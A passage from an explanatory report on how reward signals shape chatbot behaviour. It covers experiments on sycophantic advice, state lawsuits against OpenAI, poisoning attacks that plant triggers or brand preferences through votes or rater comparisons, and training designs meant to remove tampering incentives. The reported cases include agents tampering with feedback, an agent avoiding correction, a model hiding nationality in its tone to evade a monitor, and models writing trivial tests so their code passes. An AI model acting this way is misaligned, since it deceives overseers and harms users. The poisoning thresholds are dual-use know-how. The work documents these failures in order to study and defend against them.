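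This suggests that bias in users' ratings need not carry over into a reward model with broader aims. However, the preference model did little to correct the chatbot's existing bad habits. The prompts were artificial and deliberately difficult, and the judging model sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference, so the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

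### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared similar people who received different answers, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. Neither OpenAI's account nor the Claude study made this comparison.

The researchers first measured how often 11 widely used models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. The test used 11,587 requests for advice, accounts of conflicts and statements about harmful acts. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Two thousand of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent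 of cases. They also endorsed 47 per cent of the statements about harmful acts, which included lying about having sent documents and forging a supervisor's signature.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, people described a real quarrel from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

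The table compares people who received sycophantic replies with those who received critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real past conflict, live conversation | 800 | +25% | −10% |

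Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. They also trusted the adviser 6 to 9 per cent more in the first and third experiments, and were 13 per cent more willing to return with similar questions. Sycophantic replies would therefore have earned an agent more reward from explicit ratings, and probably from return visits too, although the researchers measured only how willing people said they were to return.

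Labelling the advice as AI-written would not have protected people. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply changed their judgement just as much. A warm tone made no difference to their judgement either, so removing only the gushing language would leave most of the problem in place. Stanford (2026) reports that participants considered sycophantic and critical AI equally objective. The sycophantic models rarely told users outright that they were "right" and usually supported them in neutral, academic language.

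### The person on the other side

Sycophantic advice to one person in a quarrel may deprive the other of an apology. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants wrote letters to the person they had fallen out with. After critical advice, 75 per cent of the letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent after sycophantic advice. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

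In the live conversations, sycophancy raised the average quality rating by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale and lowered willingness to make amends by 0.49. A reward based on users' ratings would include only the first effect. Return visits have the same limitation, since they don't show whether a user makes peace with, for example, a sister.

Giving the other person access to the same chatbot does not solve the problem. If a couple fall out over a cancelled holiday and each partner asks for advice separately, the chatbot can support both of them and get a thumbs-up from each. If each partner apologises or admits fault at the rates found in the letters, independently of the other, the chance that neither does so is about 6 per cent after critical advice and 25 per cent after sycophantic advice. Each partner rates only the answer they saw, so the reward does not account for the harm caused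 by the other answer.

The Claude study suggests that this matters outside the laboratory. Sharma and colleagues found that the false or unsupported beliefs Claude encouraged most often were about what other people were thinking or feeling. Some users ended relationships because of Claude's judgments about a partner who was not part of the conversation.

Being less willing to apologise isn't always harmful. In the two experiments with imagined conflicts, the forum had blamed the person participants imagined being, so an apology was probably due. Nobody judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right to stand firm. The experiments also compared affirmation only with criticism, so part of the difference could come from criticism making people more apologetic than they would have been without advice. The researchers had considered a neutral reply, but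 people often took neutral replies as support. All participants lived in the United States, and the researchers did not check whether anyone later apologised.

Researchers also disagree about which people a chatbot should be compared with. After Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised questions about the study in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* conceded that any single human standard is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. It defended the use of strangers' judgements because people often regard AI as neutral. Close friends might have been more supportive than strangers, or more critical, and the study can't show which. The choice of comparison group affects the claim that models are more sycophantic than people, but not the experimental results, which compare two kinds of reply.

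The researchers randomly assigned the replies, so they showed that sycophantic advice changes people's judgements and intentions. They did not vary the training that makes a model sycophantic, so Meng's letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, overstates the findings when it describes them as a causal link between how developers align models and how people later behave.

### What the states allege against OpenAI

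On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in a court of their own state. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states coordinated the suits and used the same lawyers, so the complaints share long identical passages. The eight complaints therefore did not come from eight independent investigations.

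The states' main allegation is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents or friends, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

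OpenAI replied that it has protections for children that many competitors lack, including parental controls, reminders to take a break and models adapted to the user's age. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it said that "no system can be perfect" but that it would keep adding safeguards. It also called for industry-wide rules. OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate it. The states doubt that the newer version is safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of its protections did not work as intended.

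Florida had already alleged a more specific motive in its complaint of 1 June, which claims that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to keep conversations going by agreeing with users (Florida Attorney General, 2026). According to ArcaMax's summary, the state argues that longer conversations produce more data and make users more likely to buy a subscription. Texas sued in October over harmful advice and a chatbot it called addictive to children, and California sued in November, alleging deceptive safety statements and risks to the public (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*; Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

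Private plaintiffs make similar allegations. In one suit, described in NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, a woman who had asked ChatGPT about autism at her therapist's suggestion says that its flattery drew her into talking to it day and night. She also says that it kept ending its answers with new questions after she repeatedly asked it to stop. Such questions tend to prolong conversations, but her account, even if accurate, doesn't establish whether OpenAI trained the model on conversation length, because a model can also learn to ask follow-up questions from raters who find them helpful.

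OpenAI's account of April 2025 describes ChatGPT's worst behaviour as unintended, which conflicts with the claim that the company deliberately designed it to be sycophantic. But the account also shows that staff knew of the risk and released the update without a test for it. Evidence of deliberate design would have to come from other sources, such as records of what the company rewarded and why.

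No court had yet tested the claims when Bernard and Hendrix wrote, four days after the eight states filed their suits. The closest precedent they mention is Meta's August 2026 settlement, which ended a trial over social media addiction among teenagers. Meta agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram and, according to Fortune, to pay $18 billion. A settlement of that size puts pressure on other companies, but it does not establish that a product's design caused a particular child's illness.

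### From a reward to one person's harm

Blaming a reward signal for an injury requires evidence that the signal changed the chatbot's behaviour and that this change caused the injury. OpenAI's account supports the first claim for one update, and the quarrel experiments support the second for one kind of advice. No study described here examines both claims for the same reward signal.

A chatbot can also learn sycophancy from the human writing it was trained on, and a company's standing instructions can encourage or reduce it, as OpenAI's emergency change in April 2025 illustrates. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, describes the link between RLHF and sycophancy in this setting as a hypothesis. It also cites evidence that users talk for longer when a chatbot endorses their delusions. This is a correlation, and someone absorbed in a delusion might both talk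 for longer and prompt more endorsements. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on AI companions, distinguishes observed problems, such as emotional reliance among some heavy users, from harms that writers infer from a company's incentives.

Even proof that an update increased harm would not establish which users it harmed. Suppose, with invented figures, that an update raises the share of flattering conversations from 20 to 50 per cent, and that a serious delusion follows 3 in 10,000 flattering conversations and 1 in 10,000 others. The overall rate then rises from 1.4 to 2 per 10,000. After the update, three quarters of the delusions would follow flattering conversations. But if the update prevented no delusions, it would be responsible for only 30 per cent of the cases, because the old model also flattered people and some users would have developed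 delusions anyway. A transcript can't show what an earlier version would have said or what would have happened to the user next.

A developer could measure both steps by training two versions of a chatbot that differ only in whether users' ratings count towards the reward, then giving them to similar groups of users for several months. The ethical objection that kept Williams and colleagues from experimenting on real people would be weaker for a company that already uses ratings. It could compare its current model with a version trained without them, so nobody in the trial would get a model expected to be more sycophantic than the one already on sale. The developer would also have to record something other than approval, such as whether users still see their friends or later regret following the chatbot's advice.

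## People who distort the feedback on purpose

The booking assistant's customers have so far rated it sincerely, even when it had misled them. But a hotel owner could pose as a customer and approve every answer that recommends the owner's hotel. The owner knows what the ratings are for, so the agent isn't exploiting a gameable user. The harm falls on travellers who later ask the assistant for advice. Protecting the person who gives the feedback wouldn't help them, because the owner is both that person and the attacker.

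### How one person can outweigh a million ratings

A reward model learns what people prefer on particular subjects as well as overall, so someone whose ratings hardly change the average over thousands of customers may still supply most of the evidence on an obscure subject. Suppose the travel company has a million comparisons between pairs of answers, of which only 50 involve the owner's hotel. Honest customers preferred the answer recommending the hotel in 25 of those. The owner then adds 200 comparisons and picks the hotel every time. The hotel now wins 225 of 250 comparisons, or 90 per cent, although the owner supplied only 0.02 per cent of the company's data.

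Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, winning 90 per cent of comparisons corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.2. If the assistant originally recommended the hotel in 5 per cent of relevant answers, training at an optimisation strength of 2 would raise that to 81 per cent. This assumes that the reward model's score for the hotel depends only on these 250 comparisons. Its training on other hotels would probably reduce the effect.

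### Changing a model with votes alone

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker with no more access than an ordinary user. The attacker could write prompts and vote answers up or down, but could not write the model's answers or edit its training data. The attack relies on the randomness of the model's answers. If the model sometimes produces a false statement, upvoting it when it appears can make it more common.

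The researchers simulated this feedback and used it to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. In the main tests, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker. They then questioned the model without the attacker's prompts. Given a true and a false statement about an invented animal, it picked the false one 65 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34 to 81 per cent. In open programming tasks, 60 per cent of the model's solutions switched off a check that protects data from interception. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer would not have noticed the problem from that test.

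About 100 poisoned examples were enough for a clear effect on the financial questions. When the researchers mixed them with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that ordinary feedback does little to counteract the attack because it concerns other subjects.

When asked open questions about the animal or the news, the model usually answered from its earlier training rather than repeating the false facts, even when 40 per cent of 5,000 examples were poisoned. False content appeared in 16 per cent of answers when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned. Insecure code was easier to spread, probably because the model could already write it. The attack also looks weaker under direct preference optimisation, although the paper describes the effects as comparable. It reports 11 per cent on the two-option questions and 5 per cent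 on open ones.

One determined person could cast a few hundred votes. But if a company trained on a random 1 per cent of the votes it received, the attacker would need to cast about 20,000 to get 200 into the training data. Hillel and colleagues did not test the attack against a commercial service or against any defence.

### Poisoned comparisons from raters

A paid rater supplies a much larger share of the data than a user does. If 40 raters divide the work equally, each provides 2.5 per cent of the comparisons. Most experiments on malicious raters involve a trigger, a word or phrase that switches on the bad behaviour. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, which makes the attack hard to discover.

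A reward model is easier to corrupt than the chatbot trained against it. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, altered a public set of about 42,500 comparisons so that harmful answers won whenever the prompt contained a secret word. Changing 0.5 per cent of them, or 212 comparisons, cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75 to 44 per cent when the word was present. To make the finished chatbot obey harmful requests, they had to change about 5 per cent, or more than 2,000 comparisons. About 3 per cent was enough if the attack covered a single topic or if the last stage of training ran twice. They assumed that nobody checked the labels and that developers used the same prompts in both stages, which helps the attacker. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap. Models trained on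 data with 10 per cent poisoned pairs learned the planted preference but only partly followed it in their own answers.

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model to weaken the attack. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) found that an attack using a trigger worked when they poisoned the most influential 0.5 per cent of the comparisons, against 4 to 5 per cent when they chose at random. Without a trigger, they had to poison about 25 per cent, even when they chose carefully. To find the most influential comparisons, they first had to train a clean copy of the model, and the best choices for one model were often useless for another.

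A company that wanted a model to praise its product would want the praise to appear without a secret trigger word. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tested this kind of attack by adding comparisons that favoured praise or criticism of names such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer and Planned Parenthood. The additions made up 1 per cent of one dataset and nearly 5 per cent of another. The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 cases. In 10 of the 12 cases involving praise, almost every answer mentioned the name favourably after three rounds of training, even when the question was unrelated. The researchers had more power than a rater would, because they wrote the poisoned answers themselves and also used them in the earlier stage where the model learns by imitation.

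Careless raters do much less damage than malicious ones. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers had to randomly swap between a sixth and a third of the labels to halve the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers. A developer can't infer from this that a model would withstand a few well-chosen false labels.

### Larger models and better filters

Larger models are not reliably safer. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned 3 per cent of the comparisons used to train 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters, so that a trigger would make them mention a chosen brand or political subject. Average success ranged from under 1 per cent to 82 per cent. Larger models were generally more vulnerable in the Qwen 2.5 family and less vulnerable in the Yi 1.5 family. How often a model mentioned the name rose roughly exponentially with the share of poisoned data.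 Fu and colleagues conclude that even tiny amounts can matter, but an exponential relationship also means that halving the share cuts the effect by more than half.

A large company can protect itself by collecting more honest feedback if an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned examples, but not if it depends on their number. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number mattered. They added documents to the text from which models first learn language, so that a trigger would make the models write gibberish. About 250 documents were enough for every model size they tested from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number also mattered more than the share when they poisoned examples used in later training,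 but they did not test human comparisons.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for another attack. They told one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, while answering ordinary questions briefly. They then removed every visible reference to the target and trained other models on the answers, and those models began to name the target as their favourite. The effect depended on the share of poisoned answers and was stronger in larger models. Rando and Tramèr also thought the share mattered more in their experiment. So a company can't assume either that growth will protect it or that 250 false ratings will corrupt any model.

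In the same study, none of 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped the attack. Even GPT-5.1-mini, given a full description of the method and the target, could not remove the poison, and having it rewrite every answer didn't help either. In most tests, though, Draganov and colleagues poisoned the entire dataset, which is more control than any single rater has. They also used examples for the model to imitate rather than comparisons.

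### What the defences cost

The travel company could count at most five comparisons per account for any hotel. The hotel owner would then need 40 accounts to get 200 comparisons counted. To make it difficult to open that many accounts, the company would have to check identities, which discourages people who prefer to give feedback anonymously. The limit also discards useful knowledge. If a wheelchair user had carefully compared answers about 30 rooms in one hotel, only five of those comparisons would count.

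People may also exaggerate without wanting to harm anyone. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares raters and users to voters who misreport their preferences to influence an election. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that a single rater can make the policy from one existing method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that matters to nobody. They also proved that with k raters, any strategyproof method, meaning one where no rater can gain by misreporting, can in the worst case deliver only 1/k of the average benefit that the best policy would provide. This limit comes from voting theory, where a fully strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

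One proposed compromise estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median. Under restrictive assumptions, raters gain little by lying, and the policy approaches the best one as raters and data increase. But the median can ignore a minority's preferences. Suppose eight of ten customers put no value on step-free access, and the other two, who can't climb stairs, value it at 10 points. The average is 2, but the median is 0, as if those two customers had no need for it. If one of the eight falsely claims a value of 1,000, the average jumps to 102 while the median stays at 0.

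Outlier checks look for ratings or accounts that differ from the rest. They often fail against careful attackers, because poisoned answers can closely resemble honest ones, as those made by Baumgärtner and colleagues did. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also describes such filters as largely ineffective against poisoned data that looks statistically ordinary. Outlier checks also flag many honest people. If one account in 1,000 is malicious, and a check flags 90 per cent of malicious accounts and 5 per cent of honest ones, fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged accounts are malicious. The honest people it flags are likely to be those with unusual needs or opinions.

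*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes using performance gaps between models to judge the quality of unvetted users' ratings, then filtering or weighting the ratings by quality. This could identify careless users without penalising every unusual opinion. However, the hotel owner could earn a good record by rating everything except the hotel honestly.

Asking several people to judge the same pair makes a lone attacker much weaker, but it offers little protection if attackers coordinate. If 2 per cent of raters are malicious and the company uses the majority verdict of three independent raters, attackers control only about 0.12 per cent of verdicts outright. Majority voting also suppresses honest minority preferences. If 10 per cent of honest raters prefer a certain kind of answer, that answer wins only 2.8 per cent of the time, and training then amplifies the majority's preference further.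 The method triples the cost of each comparison, and using it for users' ratings means showing private conversations to strangers.

When raters disagree about a fact, such as whether a hotel has a ramp, a company can check it and keep the minority's rating if it is correct. The company has no similar way to tell a sincere minority taste from a coordinated campaign.

A delay before feedback enters training gives a company time to notice sudden bursts of votes and remove fake accounts. Cursor's five-hour training cycle leaves little time for this. But a delay also postpones useful corrections, so an assistant that gives the wrong visa rule might keep giving it for another month. A patient attacker could also avoid a sudden burst by spreading 200 votes over that month, at about seven a day. Cleaning up afterwards is less dependable than waiting, since Souly and colleagues found that further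 training on clean data weakened a planted behaviour only slowly.

Developers could also take the reward model's data from a different source than the examples the chatbot imitates. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to rank a poisoned chatbot's answers, it chose few that mentioned the promoted name until most of the answers did. This defence requires a second source that the attacker can't reach. Another option is to make training itself more robust, but *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that most work on this assumes errors are random. One method that makes this assumption barely reduced the attacks in PoisonBench. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) instead proposes training that is designed to withstand a limited number of deliberately reversed labels.

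### When the operator sets the reward for private gain

These defences give the company more control over whose feedback counts, which helps travellers only if the company wants them to have good trips. Suppose the company adds 0.02 points to the assistant's reward for every pound of commission. A well-run hotel averages 4.6 stars and pays £10, for a reward of 4.8. A worse one averages 4.2 stars and pays £40, for a reward of 5.0. The assistant will learn to recommend the worse hotel, as it would with any bonus above about 0.013 points per pound.

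The assistant does what the operator rewards, without hacking its reward or deceiving the operator, so protecting the reward from tampering would only make it serve the operator more dependably. Often an operator doesn't need to train the model, since most of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested followed a sales goal in their instructions. But instructions leave a written record, unlike a preference instilled by training, which a single employee might add without the company's knowledge. Draganov and colleagues designed their experiment with such "secret loyalties" in mind, where a model covertly advances someone's interests. Audits of their finished models sometimes detected the planted attitude, but did worse when only a password activated it.

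A company can guard against a dishonest employee by logging changes to the reward and requiring a second person to approve them. This slows development and achieves nothing if the company's leaders want the commission. An outside auditor could test whether the assistant's recommendations change when the commissions do. However, an assistant that has already learned to favour certain hotels might keep recommending them whatever they pay, so the auditor would also need to see how the company calculated the reward during training. Companies have commercial reasons to keep that secret. Customers are unlikely to expose the problem, because someone who has a decent stay at the worse hotel may never learn that the assistant could have recommended a better one.

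## Training designs that remove the motive to influence people

Identity checks and vote limits keep some dishonest ratings out of the reward, but the booking assistant can still raise an honest customer's rating by influencing the customer. Researchers have therefore tried to change training to break a link between this influence and the reward, so that neither planning nor training favours it. These designs do not reduce the agent's ability to influence people.

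### Judging plans by today's standard

Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that plans ahead while its reward function may change. Normally such an agent adds up the rewards it expects, each computed by whatever function will be in force at the time. Under current-reward-function optimisation, an idea they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, it scores the whole predicted future with the function in force now, at time k:

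$$\text{usual: }\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\qquad\text{current function: }\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Suppose the operator gives the assistant one point for each trip without a complaint, and four of the next ten trips will bring complaints. If the assistant could talk the operator into ignoring complaints, the total points the operator gives would rise from 6 to 10. If all ten trips are instead scored by the operator's current rule, the total is 6 whether or not the operator is persuaded, so the assistant gains nothing from the conversation.

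Correcting an agent changes the reward function that its later choices will follow. An agent that takes this into account when planning has a reason to prevent the correction. In the grid where the agent starts out collecting rocks although the user wants diamonds, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Such behaviour would be a problem for an operator about to fix a mistake. Another version plans as if its current reward function would never change, so it has no reason to seek or avoid correction. It makes no detour around the user, receives the new reward function and collects diamonds. However, it also does nothing to protect its reward function from accidental damage.

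The argument assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This is reasonable when the reward function is a file on a computer, but doubtful when it is a person's judgement. An operator who comes to love package tours might also sign contracts with tour companies, and those contracts could make it easier to avoid complaints even under the old reward function. The assistant would then have a reason to change the operator's tastes. A person also can't score the thousands of imagined futures that a planning agent compares, so in practice a frozen reward model would have to do it, and the agent could exploit that model's mistakes.

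### Feedback from events that never happened

Everitt and colleagues' other main remedy is a form of uninfluenceable learning, in which the agent learns from what people would have said if it had not influenced them. Developers define this hypothetical case by writing a safe policy that the agent will not actually follow, such as sending one neutral request for a rating and then waiting.

The agent may still have a reason to find out more about the feedback people would have given under the safe policy, and Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent seeking information about a user's preferences might interrogate the user forcefully. The agent may also ignore real corrections. Suppose it invents a booking, and the angry customer asks the company to penalise invented bookings. Under the safe policy, the agent would not have invented the booking and the customer would not have made the request,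 so the agent may disregard it. The researchers suggest letting people replace the whole learning process with a fixed reward function, and building the agent so that it has no reason to resist the change.

An operator with fixed standards can still receive false evidence. To address this, Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's suggestion of basing reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world. In one of their gridworld examples, an agent can stick pictures of diamonds over its camera lens. A reward based on the camera image would count the pictures, while one based on the agent's beliefs would count only the diamonds the agent believes are real. Likewise, an assistant that forged a hotel's confirmation would earn nothing for it, because the assistant would still believe there was no room. But developers would have to interpret the assistant's beliefs correctly, and the assistant would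 sometimes have to find out whether a room really existed.

These results come from causal diagrams and worked examples on small grids. Everitt and colleagues left it to later work to turn them into practical training methods and test them.

### Rating an action the agent did not perform

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tested a simpler change on neural networks. At each step, decoupled approval works as follows:

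1. The agent draws an action from its policy and performs it.
2. It independently draws another action, called the query, from the same policy.
3. A supervisor rates the query, taking its long-term consequences into account.
4. Training makes the query more or less likely according to the rating. The performed action gets no credit.

Suppose the supervisor would normally give 4 points to an honest report and 2 to a gift voucher that the company doesn't want the assistant to hand out. Receiving a voucher puts the supervisor in a good mood, which raises every rating by 3. If the supervisor rates the action just performed, the voucher gets 5 points and the honest report gets 4. Now suppose the assistant hands out vouchers half the time and the supervisor instead rates a query, which is an action chosen independently of the one performed. The good mood then adds an average of 1.5 points to the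 rating of either action, so the honest report averages 5.5 and the voucher 3.5. The honest report stays two points ahead however often the supervisor is in a good mood.

The mathematical guarantee depends on the influence raising all ratings equally. If d is the honest rating of query k in state s, and the performed action leads to state s′, the recorded rating must have the form

$$\tilde d=d(s,k)+c(s')$$

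where c may depend on what the agent did but not on the query. Persuasion often breaks this condition. Suppose the voucher comes with a message arguing that vouchers are a sign of good service, and the message adds 3 points only to the supervisor's rating of vouchers. If the assistant sends it in a share p of cases, a voucher query averages 2 + 3p. Decoupling still favours the honest report while p is below two thirds, but beyond that point the habit reinforces itself. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising, and suspect that the method still works when the agent rarely chooses them.

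The researchers tested it in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two movable blocks records the feedback, so an agent can change its score by pushing a block. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded and true feedback ever differed by more than 10. The table shows results for two families of training method: policy gradients, which adjust action probabilities directly, and Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action.

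| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the performed action, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the performed action, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
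| Comparison agent trained on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The comparison agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent presumably reflects accidents. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from switching to one-step approval. Agents with ordinary approval did not seek out the blocks, but tampered when they came across them on the way to an apple. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

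The detector had caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent that it had not seen before. But an agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

No people took part. The approval came from a network that the researchers had already trained on the true reward, so it was accurate but did not account for tampering. A human supervisor would have to judge the consequences of an action that nobody performed, which is harder than judging one with visible results.

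### Ignoring reward gained through a person's opinions

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a method that lets developers name a part of the world that the agent should not use as a means to an end. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political opinions are an example, because few people would trust a company to decide which opinions its software should promote.

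The agent then chooses the action a that would earn the most if the delicate variable Z developed as it would have under some default action ā:

$$\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,U(a,\,Z_{\bar a})\,\right]$$

Suppose a customer would rate a mountain trek at 4 and a package tour at 3, but a month of enthusiastic messages would raise the tour to 5. An ordinary agent that plans far enough ahead sends the messages and books the tour. If the customer's tastes are treated as the delicate variable, which the agent should have no incentive to influence, the agent values the tour at 3 whatever it sends, so it books the trek.

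Developers can estimate the undisturbed tastes by simulating a trusted policy, predicting how tastes usually change, or holding them at today's values. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier designs are special cases of this approach. For example, using the current reward function is equivalent to holding the reward function fixed, and decoupled approval is equivalent to taking a separate sample from the agent's own policy as the default.

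In one of their tests, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person beside a river is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The path-specific agent takes the long route because it calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path. If the person has fallen in for some other reason, it takes the short route. The design removes the incentive to create a weakness but not to exploit one that already exists. The therapy chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained found users whose feedback could already be gamed, so protecting users' opinions in this way would not have stopped the chatbots.

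The researchers also used the simulated news readers from Krueger and colleagues' study, treating readers' interests as delicate. Interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, accuracy was similar, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. But interests still drifted, even with random recommendations, because the simulated readers always became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the motive protects people only if influence without a motive is mostly harmless. The researchers call this condition stability and consider it hard to prove.

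They deliberately left readers' loyalty unprotected because they thought good service may earn it. With a companion chatbot, loyalty might be a form of dependence and what most needs protecting from the system's influence. Developers must decide what to protect, draw a reliable causal diagram, and observe or simulate what people believe. Experiments alone can't reveal these effects over more than one step, so estimates made outside a simulation depend on further assumptions.

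### MONA and the overseer's foresight

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that come later, so an agent can learn to spend days winning an operator's trust before taking advantage of it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls a scheme multi-step reward hacking if it needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. A flattering answer that immediately earns a high rating is single-step reward hacking.

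MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The agent maximises only the reward for its current step, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_i+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}r_j\Big]\qquad\qquad\text{MONA: } r_i^{I}+r_i^{A}$$

At step i, r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval. In ordinary training, the booking assistant learns the value of asking which dates suit a customer from the star rating at the end of the trip. With MONA, it learns that value from the approval of an overseer who expects the question to help. In the earlier example of the pliable operator, the perfect scores that follow the two days of preparation would not count towards a MONA agent's reward for preparing. The agent would prepare only if the overseer rated preparation more than 0.4 points above honest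 work.

An action has no causal path to any reward after the current step. It can still affect the current approval, so the agent can gain by making the overseer expect too much of the action.

### Tests with code, loans and a camera

The first two tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, on two-step tasks. Ordinary training and MONA scored each step the same way and differed only in whether the second step's score also counted towards the first.

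In the programming test, the model wrote ten test cases for a problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model scored the test cases for validity and correctness but not for how much they covered. The program's score depended mainly on the share of the model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for long code. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but solved more problems correctly on independent tests. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much. They suspect this instruction changed how it explored.

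The loan test is closer to the problem of harm to bystanders. The model summarised an invented loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that the "correct" decision always matched nationality (accept the Welsh, reject the English) but matched the applicant's finances only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. A model that used only finances could therefore average at most

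$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4$$

while one that used nationality could reach 1. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4 and received almost no penalties. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher whose income barely covered her expenses, it described her debts as low. For an English teacher with the same finances, it stressed how little money she had left. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the swap did not change its score.

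The monitor did not cause the concealment, though. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned reward, and the model still hid it in the tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

The last test, Camera Dropbox, uses a four-by-four grid. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects that the box has gone in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two boxes and collect two points instead of one. The intended reward would subtract a point for the second box, for a total of zero. The researchers varied the agent's horizon, which is how far ahead it looks, from one step to the whole episode. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked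 the camera. As the approval became noisier, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, although agents with some intermediate horizons still avoided blocking the camera.

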